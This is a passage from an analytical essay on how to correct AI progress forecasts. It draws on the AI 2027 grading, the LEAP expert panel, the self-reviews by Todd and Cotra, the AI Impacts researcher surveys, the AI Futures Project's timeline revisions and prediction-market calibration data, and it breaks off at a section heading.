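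*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by AI Futures Project in February 2026, estimated that AI progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year compared with a predicted $18 billion. Growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can handle was on pace with the path that the scenario authors' model produced, but was only 66% as fast as on the graph they had published, which contained an error.

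*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90% by the middle of 2026. The February correction, at a pace of 65%, would have moved an event that the original scenario places 12 months ahead to 18.5 months ahead. If the true pace is 75%, the event comes after 16 months, so the correction is 2.5 months too late and the scenario is four months too early. If the true pace is 90%, the correction is five months too late and the scenario is just over one month too early. The two are equally wrong at a pace of about 79%, near the middle of the new range.

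Some of the change from 65% came from the grading, because the authors dropped older predictions from the second evaluation, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions that actual results had most clearly fallen short of. The scenario also described the course of events that its authors thought most likely, and their median dates were later. Part of the shortfall was therefore not an error in their median forecasts, and adjusting their median dates for all of it would have corrected too much.

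### The expert panel's first results

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel, began in the summer of 2025. Its members had the XPT's results to learn from, or at least news of the AI developments behind those results, but their forecasts for 2026 were also too low.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel answered a question about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a new OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed, five years earlier than the median expert expected. The test had only 15 problems at that level, so each was worth nearly seven percentage points. Even so, adding the MATH error to the 14% forecast, which gives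 53%, would have worked well here, though the same correction would have made the AI Digest forecasts much less accurate.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined the forecasting panel in August 2025. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. According to his *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. By September 2026 it had reached 94%.

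Who made the forecast mattered more here than how recent it was. Respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted 40% for the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right, although they forecast months earlier than the panel and with less evidence. The panel's forecast for the same benchmark was further off, even though it allowed an extra year for AI to improve.

In April 2026, METR's record for the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. That is close to the average rate since 2019, which the panel may have extrapolated. But progress had been faster since 2024, and a new model nearly reached 3.4 hours before the survey closed. Todd forecast six hours, which implies a doubling about every four months.

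The panel's longer-range answers imply much slower progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2030. To get there from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, task length would need to double only once every two and a half to three years. If progress continued at even the old rate, a correction learned from the 2026 question would therefore be far too small for the 2030 question.

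Superforecasters expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks in 2028, two years sooner than experts did. In the XPT, the experts had expected faster AI progress than the superforecasters. An analyst who gave experts more weight because of the XPT's AI results would, by 2026, have favoured the group that expected slower progress on this question.

The revenue forecast was also too low again. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. The AI Digest survey had been too low by a factor of 1.9, and multiplying the superforecasters' figure by that factor would have given about $170 billion. We don't know yet whether that is too high, but the correction was in the right direction.

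### The Millennium Prize problems

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of them. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

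Forecasters who gave high estimates often cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Those who gave low estimates thought that the problems needed deep new ideas that current AI couldn't produce, and some pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. Other forecasters were no more optimistic. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027 and cited a December 2024 survey of AI researchers whose median date was about 2054.

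In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Nearly everyone had expected a solution much later, but by the official record their forecasts may look too early. The Clay Institute recognises a solution only once two years have passed since publication and mathematicians have generally accepted it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he lowered his forecast for 2027 to 2% because of this rule. For 2030, when the rule matters less, he gave 40%, twice the panel's median.

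The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve "no", which would give Mayland's 2% a better Brier score than the experts' 10%. An analyst who looked only at the scores would conclude that the experts had been too optimistic about AI and would adjust their next forecasts downward. But Mayland's forecast was extreme because he had read the rules closely, and extremizing everyone else's 10% would have credited them with knowledge they may not have had.

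Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) collects forecasts of when an AI working independently will solve one of these problems and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The forecast moved away from the truth before the event. The median was December 2033 when 14 people had forecast and December 2035 when 17 had. The chance of a solution before 2030 fell from 39% to 27%. With so few people, three newcomers could have caused the whole change.

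### Two forecasters who reviewed their own errors

Todd and Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher now at METR, both publish reviews of their own forecasts. By the start of 2026 they knew they had made mistakes, and both tried to do better.

Todd names two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also hadn't fully understood how benchmark scores rise. When scores are low, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecast that adds the same number of points each year will be too low. This is one reason to measure errors in log odds.

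He says that he had corrected both by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. His two clear misses, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, come from 2025, and his forecast of six hours for task length looked on track in October 2026. But he admits that his forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' yearly revenue rate at the end of 2026 may turn out too high. If so, his forecasts needed correcting upward in 2025 and downward a year later.

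Cotra had the third-best record in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026, she reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her 2025 forecasts had been too optimistic for nearly every benchmark and much too low for revenue, which she had forecast at about $17 billion. Subtracting her past error would have lowered her benchmark forecasts for 2026.

She didn't do that when she forecast METR's other measure, the length of task that AI completes half the time. The record was then just under five hours. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised her median to 24 hours because progress might have sped up. In February a new model reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already looked much too low and guessed that the true year-end figure would be over 100 hours.

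So she adjusted in the right direction but not by enough, and relying on her own record would have moved her forecast in the wrong direction. The halfway adjustment that Todd says he had given up by then is roughly what she did in January. That doesn't show that he learned better than she did, because he made his task-length forecast about three months after hers, when the February result was already public, and on a different measure.

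Cotra's forecast of 24 hours may also never be scored properly, because METR's set of tasks is nearly saturated and its uncertainty range for the February model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A forecaster's record can therefore end just when AI starts doing much better than she expected.

In January she also described ten tasks, giving AI an 80% chance of managing each of five by the end of the year and a 20% chance for each of the other five. She scored them in mid-August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). AI had clearly managed two of the likely tasks, playing a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and probably a third. It had arguably managed one of the unlikely tasks, producing research good enough for a top mathematics journal. Planning a wedding for 100 guests was still far off. With more than four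 months left, these results were already close to the four likely tasks and one unlikely task she had expected by December, and she judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had forecast.

Even so, she did not apply that figure mechanically to bigger questions, such as when AI will automate AI research. She had picked the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. People whose judgement she respects had also told her in January that her forecasts were probably too bullish.

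### What the changing groups and questions hide

Here are the forecasts in the order in which people made them:

| Forecasters | Made in | Too slow on | About right or too fast on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's first contest | 2021 | MATH, MMLU | |
| XPT | June–Oct 2022 | Benchmarks, Olympiad gold | Climate technology (too fast) |
| AI Digest respondents | Around end of 2024 | Revenue, Cybench, OSWorld | FrontierMath, RE-Bench (right); SWE-bench Verified, public concern (too fast) |
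| Cotra | Dec 2024 | Revenue, FrontierMath | Other benchmarks (too fast) |
| *AI 2027* | Apr 2025 | Revenue | SWE-bench Verified, overall pace (too fast) |
| LEAP | Aug 2025–May 2026 | Coding, mathematics, task length, revenue | |
| Todd | Aug–Dec 2025 | FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro | |
| Cotra | Jan 2026 | Task length, mathematics | Logistics, video (on track) |

The drift in this list comes mostly from changes in who was forecasting, rather than from forecasters learning. In the first four rows, forecasts were badly wrong in 2021 and 2022 and about right on benchmarks by the end of 2024. But the XPT's forecasters had records in geopolitics or careers in a field of study, while the AI Digest's were readers of an AI newsletter who mostly expected human-level machines soon. When the Forecasting Research Institute went back to experts and superforecasters in 2025, they made the earlier error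 again.

Choosing forecasters who expect fast progress isn't a dependable fix either. Todd finds that AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and that things they promised in six months took six to eighteen. *2025 in AI predictions* lists people who expected much faster progress than occurred, including one who predicted a score of 75% on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. The best score by then was 37%.

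The questions also changed. MATH and MMLU are no longer useful as tests, and forecasters' errors on them are weak evidence of how they will err on public opinion or company revenue. Even within one survey, errors differed so much between questions that there was no single bias to correct.

Some of the error may have had nothing to do with the forecasters' judgement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many benchmarks into one scale and extended the trend with a statistical formula, which would also have underestimated the past year's progress. A panel that only extended past trends would have made the same mistake.

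The forecasts for 2026 may also look worse than they are because they were reviewed before they came due. A forecast that AI will score 32% by December is proved too low as soon as AI scores 33%, even in March, but a forecast of 90% can't be proved too high until the year ends. Todd wrote his review in October and Cotra hers in March and August, when only forecasts of too little progress could have been proved wrong. AI beat the forecasts on FrontierMath and task length by too much for this to explain, but anyone who averaged the errors known so far would overestimate how much to add to the next forecast.

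Measuring how much of an old bias forecasters have corrected on their own requires the same people to answer similar questions in two successive rounds, with known outcomes for both. Todd and Cotra come closest to this, but each is one person who graded their own handful of results. LEAP could provide this data for several hundred people. Many of its forecasts for 2026 resolve at the end of December, and returning members' next answers would show how much they adjust after seeing how low those forecasts were.

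## Surveys and panels on AI timelines and risk

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when machines will outdo people at every task, or of whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so an analyst who wants to correct them has to estimate the correction from errors on short-range questions. That makes sense only if the same bias affects both kinds of forecast. We can partly test this before the long-range questions resolve, by checking how much long-range forecasts depend on things other than the expected speed of AI progress, and whether people who do well on short-range questions make different long-range forecasts from everyone else.

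### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* covers the 2022 round, with 738 respondents from two conferences, and the 2023 round, with 2,778 respondents from six venues. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people and 15% took part, according to its *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI risk wouldn't be especially likely to answer. These are the years by which the pooled forecast gave a 50% chance:

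| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines could take over every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The date for tasks barely moved in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in about 15 months, during which ChatGPT came out. The date for occupations moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. An analyst who extrapolated from the first two surveys would have expected little change in the date for tasks and a further delay in the date for occupations.

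Nearer milestones moved much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both asked about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. On average, the forecast dates moved one year earlier, but 11 of the 32 moved later. Most of these tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Still, researchers evidently didn't get their long-range dates by adding up their short-range ones, and that is a reason to doubt that an error in one carries over to the other.

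The larger sample probably didn't cause the shift, since respondents from the four new venues and the original two had similar opinions. But the surveys mostly reached different people each time, so they can't show how many individuals changed their minds.

### How much the wording matters

The 2023 survey randomly assigned respondents different versions of its questions about human-level AI. Half gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone being reached. The other half gave the probability that it would be reached within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The survey also asked what fraction of the way to human level respondents' own fields had come during their careers, which gives another timeline estimate if progress continues at the same rate.

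| Question | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Every task, respondents name the year | 17 |
| Respondents' own field, from progress so far | 19 |
| Every task, both versions pooled | 24 |
| Every task, respondents name the probability | 34 |
| Every occupation | 93 |

Answers to the two versions of the question about every task differ by a factor of two. Respondents were randomly assigned to a version, so the two halves should hold nearly the same beliefs, and the wording made the difference. Each version would need a different correction for the speed of progress. The usual short-range question ("What will the best score be in December?") is too unlike either version to show which is more accurate.

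AI Impacts pooled its survey responses by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement calls. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* analyses such surveys and estimates that the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. An analyst could present either that result or the 50% chance by 2047 as what AI researchers believe.

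AI Impacts ran another round in late 2024. In October 2025, Katja Grace said its results were coming soon, and the April 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues still relies on the 2023 figures. The median date of about 2054 that Todd cites for AI solving a Millennium Prize problem probably comes from the 2024 round. The researchers had expected a wait of nearly 30 years, but OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution less than two years after the survey, about 17 times as fast as forecast. Applying that ratio to the 24-year wait from the 2023 survey would mean that machines could do every task better than people by early 2025. An analyst who borrows a correction therefore has to choose which resolved question to borrow it from, and the one with the largest miss is a bad choice.

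### Estimates of risk

The risk estimates depend much less on wording. The 2023 survey asked about extinction or similar outcomes in four ways, and the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. Respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5%. Grace reports that the median has been at least 5% in every round, even when the expected arrival of human-level AI moved by 13 years between rounds.

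This consistency doesn't mean that 5% is accurate, because people may choose it as a convenient way to express a small but serious chance. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives a median of 5% and a mean of 9% for an "extremely bad" outcome, so using the mean instead of the median nearly doubles the pooled forecast.

Extremizing makes a much bigger difference. Moving 5% away from a midpoint of 50% with the factor of 1.73 gives 0.6%. If researchers would instead have said 1% before they had any evidence of their own, the same factor moves 5% up to 15%. The corrected forecast would differ by a factor of about 25 depending on an assumption the analyst can't check.

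### Asking the same people again

LEAP avoids the problem of changing respondents by returning to the same ones. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel is due to run for three years. In the summer of 2025, its members estimated how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Members spread their probability over the levels, which gives each person an expected level. LEAP repeated the question in the spring of 2026, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the averages for people who answered both times:

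| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Newcomers can't have caused the rise among the 264 experts and superforecasters, though members who dropped out may have changed their views differently from those who stayed. The average also obscures changes in both directions, with 15% of participants raising their estimate by more than one level and 11% lowering it by more than one level.

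Surveying the same people again doesn't show why they changed their minds. AI improved a great deal in those nine months. A superforecaster whose estimate was sound in 2025 would still have raised it if AI had improved more than she expected. Another might have raised hers because she realised she tends to underestimate AI. An analyst needs to know which happened, because only the second forecaster has reduced her bias.

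A longer series would help show whether members react too slowly to new evidence. If a forecaster already uses all the evidence she has, later rises and falls in her probability should roughly cancel out. A single rise is therefore not a sign of bias, but an average that rises wave after wave suggests that members react too slowly. LEAP could find out more quickly by showing a random half of its returning members their own past errors. Both halves would see the same news, so any difference between their next forecasts would come from the feedback.

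### A date that depends on a vote

The same wave of LEAP included a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional who is better than 90% of their peers. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. All these dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance.

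The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI won't arrive this century. To include it, we need the date by which the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. That date is about 2058, halfway between 2050 and 2065. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers, but it puts the panel's even chance of AGI about eight years after the headline date.

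Members are forecasting their colleagues' opinions as well as the progress of AI. Someone who expects AI to meet the definition in 2040, and her colleagues to argue about it for five years, should answer 2045. The speed of AI progress affects when AI meets the definition, but not how long the argument lasts. LEAP is planned to run for three years and will end long before 2050, so somebody would have to reconvene a panel for the vote. Its members might have a stricter or looser idea of AGI than today's members.

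LEAP asked its members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a particular scenario, and the average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute initially reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected its report after readers objected. A share and a probability are different, since an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario assigns zero probability to a majority choosing it. Converting such a share to log odds and extremizing it would produce a number with no clear meaning.

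### The AI Futures Project changes direction twice

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project have published their dates for AGI often enough that we can see what happens to a correction between revisions. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their medians back to 2018. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, a stricter standard than LEAP's.

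| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2029 at the start of the year | 2050 in July |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Lifland used errors on short-range questions to correct his long-range forecast. In 2021 his median was 2060, and he tended to discount early dates because he thought people drawn to AI and AI safety were biased towards them. When AI did much better on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks than he and other forecasters had expected, he moved his median to 2050. This cut the time remaining until his median date from 38 years to 28, a far smaller change than one might expect from the size of the benchmark errors.

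Lifland then moved the date earlier in each of his next four published revisions, to 2031. By April 2025, an analyst would have seen five revisions in the same direction and could reasonably have concluded that he adjusted too slowly. The obvious correction would have been to move his date even earlier. But Lifland moved it later in his next two revisions, to 2033 and then 2035, partly because he had found errors in the project's model.

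Between January 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to the end of 2030. An analyst who concluded that he was habitually about four years too early might have added four years to the new date, giving late 2034. But in April 2026 he and Lifland moved their dates about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the task length needed to automate coding from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him.

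The *AI 2027* project graded progress in 2025 at 65% of the scenario's pace. If progress had stayed at that pace, AI would have automated coding in 2028, consistent with Kokotajlo's April median of mid-2028. By August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* had revised the pace upwards, and Kokotajlo's median was November 2027. Lifland's was January 2030, with a 10% chance that automation would come after October 2070.

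In November 2026 the project's views changed much more. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months sooner than in the scenario. Three months before the update, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. All the forecasters now think that an AI good enough to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

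A correction based on the slow year of 2025 would therefore have pushed their forecasts away from where they ended up in 2026. The new forecasts may be wrong too, because most of the change rests on one METR report whose estimate is uncertain. METR would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3. The two pace figures also measure different things, since 65% was a grade for many kinds of prediction and the five-month lead concerns only how much AI speeds up research. But whichever date proves best, the sign of last year's error was little help in predicting the direction of the next revision. The doubling time of task length and the rate at which AI was speeding up research were better guides, and the forecasters relied on them.

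### Do accurate forecasters hold different views on risk?

Analysts can also use short-range questions to give more weight to forecasters with better records, without adjusting anyone's forecasts. The choice of forecasters can matter more than any correction. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of Anthropic staff but only 39% of US adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The staff see new models before the public, and they also work for a company with a stake in the answer.

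The XPT let researchers test whether forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions could help settle disagreements about risk. In that tournament, 5% of the experts and superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below about one in a million, and another 5% put it above 37%. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

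On average, accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones, so weighting by accuracy would have barely changed the pooled risk estimate. This record therefore doesn't support either side.

Accurate forecasters may still know more about long-term risk, but we can't tell from the XPT until its long-range questions resolve. The test for a correlation between accuracy and views on risk was also weak. With at most 169 participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant. If only 30% of the variation in accuracy scores reflected lasting differences in skill and the rest was luck, a true correlation of 0.25 between skill and views on risk would show up as only about 0.14. The test could easily have missed a modest relationship, though probably not a strong one.

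The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. This question is much closer to the long-range ones, but a single outcome can't establish which group has the better judgement.

LEAP's organisers also want to know what their most accurate forecasters believe about other topics. LEAP has more members and keeps asking new questions, so its accuracy scores should depend less on luck. But if the accurate members hold the same long-range views as everyone else, weighting by accuracy will again leave the pooled forecast unchanged.

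### Moving a median date three ways

LEAP's median expert put AGI in 2050, which in the spring of 2026 was 24 years away. In the same wave, the median expert's forecast for METR's task-length record implied about 1.2 doublings by the end of the year. Todd's forecast, which looked on track in October, implied two. If he is right, task length grew about 1.7 times as fast as the panel expected. An analyst can borrow this speed error for the AGI date:

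corrected wait = forecast wait / 1.7ᶜ

Here c is the share of the correction that she applies. With c = 1 she divides the 24 years by 1.7 and gets 14. With c = ½ she divides by 1.3 and gets 18. The results for the whole range are:

| Correction | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
| Half | 2036 | 2044 | 2056 |
| Full | 2034 | 2040 | 2049 |

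These dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Faster progress should also raise the panel's 80% probability of that, because arrival dates as late as about 2150 on the panel's schedule would move into this century. The panel's answers don't include the probability that AGI arrives between 2100 and 2150, so an analyst would have to guess it to complete the correction.

One reason to apply the full correction is that the members get no feedback on a forecast for 2050, so they have had little chance to correct it. Some people who do get constant feedback still adjust too little. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by AI company employees, the researcher Stephanie Chan writes that AI keeps surprising her "no matter how often I update my predictions". The panel also expected growth in task length to slow sharply after 2026, so the caution that made its short-range forecast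 too low may also have influenced its long-range date.

But the full correction assumes that AI will progress 1.7 times as fast as the panel expects for the whole period. If the faster pace lasts only three years, AI gains about two extra years of progress, and the date moves only to 2048. Part of the wait may also not depend on the speed of AI progress. If the panel expects to need five years to agree that AGI has arrived, the correction should apply only to the other 19 years, which gives 2042 instead of 2040.

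Other forecasters' records give little support for the correction's assumption that errors on benchmarks carry over to long-range dates. The AI Digest respondents were about right on benchmarks for 2025, so under this assumption their long-range dates need little correction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that half of them expected human-level machines by 2030 and 90% by 2040. The AI Futures Project calls it naive to read their success on benchmarks as support for those dates. If errors about the speed of benchmark progress explained most of the disagreement about long-range dates, correcting LEAP's experts should bring their date close to 2030, but the full correction brings it only to 2040. The two surveys defined human-level AI differently, which may account for some of the remaining ten years, but much of the disagreement is probably about what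 benchmarks leave out.

Leaving the date at 2050 avoids these assumptions. The researcher surveys also support leaving it there, since a change of wording doubled the forecast wait, a larger effect than the whole speed correction. But keeping 2050 requires assuming that the panel misjudged the pace of AI over eight months and judged it correctly over 24 years. Errors can cancel like that, but there's no particular reason to expect it.

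The half correction limits how far off the forecast is if either extreme is right. Its date of 2044 misses 2040 by four years and 2050 by six. Halving is a sensible default when an analyst has no idea how much of an error will persist, but it helps only if the answer lies between the two extremes. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027 and 2028, all three dates are much too late. Todd's halfway forecasts in 2025 were also too low.

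For the forecasts that LEAP collected in the spring of 2026, the half correction seems the best of the three, mainly because the members hadn't yet seen how far off their task-length forecast was. That reason will no longer hold when they answer again. Suppose that the speed error does apply to the AGI date, so that 2040 is right, and that after reading about their miss the members move their median to 2043 at the start of 2027. Dividing the remaining 16 years by 1.7 would give 2036, four years too early, when the members' own date was only three years too late. The half correction would give 2039, which is also too early but still the most accurate of the three, and only because the members had corrected just part of their error.

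## Prediction markets: do known biases survive in the price?

Someone who finds a bias in a market price can bet against it and so move the price, whereas publishing a correction to a survey leaves the survey's forecast unchanged. If traders remove known biases this way, an analyst who adjusts the price for an old bias corrects for it twice.

### How bets become a probability

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 60 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 70% expects to gain 10 cents by buying it, while one who puts the chance at 50% expects to gain 10 cents by buying the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen, for 40 cents. The price moves until the two sides want equal numbers of contracts.

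How people bet determines which probability that price represents. If traders choose their stakes to make their money grow as fast as possible in the long run, the price is the average of their probabilities, weighted by their money. With $900 behind a forecast of 70% and $100 behind one of 40%, the price is 67 cents. If the event happens, the first trader ends up with about $940 and the second with about $60, so the trader with the better forecast now has more weight in the price, without an analyst adjusting for track records.

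The price also depends on how traders bet. If everybody stakes the same sum on whichever side looks better to them, the price equals the share of traders who bet on "yes". When 60% of traders put the probability at 65% and the rest put it at 20%, the price is 60 cents, although the average belief is 47%. The economist Charles Manski warned in 2006 that prices and average beliefs can differ. Le (2026) notes in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* that later work found the gap to be small in most cases.

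Traders can profit from a predictable bias. If contracts priced at 70 cents pay out 83% of the time, someone who buys all of them gains an average of about 13 cents on each, and such buying should raise the price to near 83 cents. Traders can do this using only the record of past errors, without knowing why the price was too low. An analyst uses the same record to fit a correction.

Some traders say they are doing this with AI. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports meeting a startup founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the exchange Kalshi in seven months. Founders whose programs lost money are less likely to talk about their results at conferences, so the anecdote is weak evidence of how large the remaining errors are.

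### Why a bias might last anyway

A bias can survive in the price because betting against it ties up money. Suppose a contract costs 5 cents and should cost 2. A trader who bets against it pays 95 cents and gains 3 cents on average, a return of about 3%. If the contract runs for a year and a savings account pays 4%, she earns more from the savings account, even though the contract's price is two and a half times what it should be. A fee of one cent would take a third of her gain. In *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem*, Johnson recalls that people could still earn pennies on the dollar by betting on Joe Biden weeks after he had clearly won the 2020 election.

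Thin trading also limits the reward. If only 40 contracts are available at 70 cents, gaining 13 cents on each brings in about $5, which doesn't pay for much research. But thin trading may matter less than this suggests. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, found that markets with more money in them weren't generally more accurate. Interesting questions attract more money and may also be harder, so Decker looked at what happens when traders on the exchange Polymarket win a bet and put the winnings into other markets they already trade in. The extra money didn't change prices in the short run. A market that people expect to be large could still attract better forecasters over time.

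Many people bet for fun. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, sports made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026) reports that about 3% of traders make the prices accurate, and that the majority pay for this accuracy with their losses. So casual bettors may distort prices, but they also reward the traders who correct those prices. Le finds that sports prices are well calibrated in the last two days before an event, which suggests that betting for fun isn't enough to create a lasting bias where good information is plentiful.

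Bettors tend to pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones, and this favourite–longshot bias has persisted long after it became publicly known. Le traces the finding to a 1949 study of horse racing. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien documented it in US election markets in 2008, as Undark (2026) reports, and Le finds it again in data up to the end of 2025. This history shows that publishing a bias isn't enough to remove it. Because the markets and bettors were different, it doesn't show that a bias of a given size lasts from one year to the next on one exchange.

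Prices can also miss information that people outside the market have. Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compared Polymarket with a panel of superforecasters on 25 interest-rate decisions by central banks. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.102 and Polymarket's was 0.126. The sample is small, and Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells the superforecasts. Still, anyone with those forecasts could presumably have traded on the difference.

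### 292 million trades

Le examined 292 million trades in 327,000 yes/no contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to 31 December 2025. For each group of trades, Le fitted the recalibration formula and concentrated on the slope, which is above 1 when prices are too close to 50 cents. These are some of the slopes for Kalshi, by the time left until the contract closed:

| Subject | Under 1 hour | 12–24 hours | 2 days to a week | Over a month |
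|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency prices | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

A few days before closing, a price of 70 cents on a political contract corresponded to a probability of about 83%. In the last hour of a weather contract, the same price corresponded to about 64%. More than a month before closing, prices were too close to 50 cents on every subject except entertainment.

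The political bias is too large for interest or fees to explain. At 4% a year, holding a 70-cent contract for a week costs about a twentieth of a cent in lost interest, while the average gain was about 13 cents. Le suggests that committed supporters on both sides place large bets that cancel out, which keeps the price near the middle. This fits the Kalshi data, where trades of more than 100 political contracts had a slope of 1.74, compared with 1.19 for trades of a single contract. On Polymarket, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

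The evidence is weaker than the number of trades suggests, because one election settles many contracts at once. Le's Kalshi data include 4.9 million political trades but only 6,609 political contracts. Contracts on the Electoral College had some of the highest slopes, and most of them presumably concern the 2024 election. Polymarket's political prices were underconfident too, but its traders were betting on much the same events in the same years, so this confirms the pattern on another exchange but not for another election.

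### A million resolved forecasts

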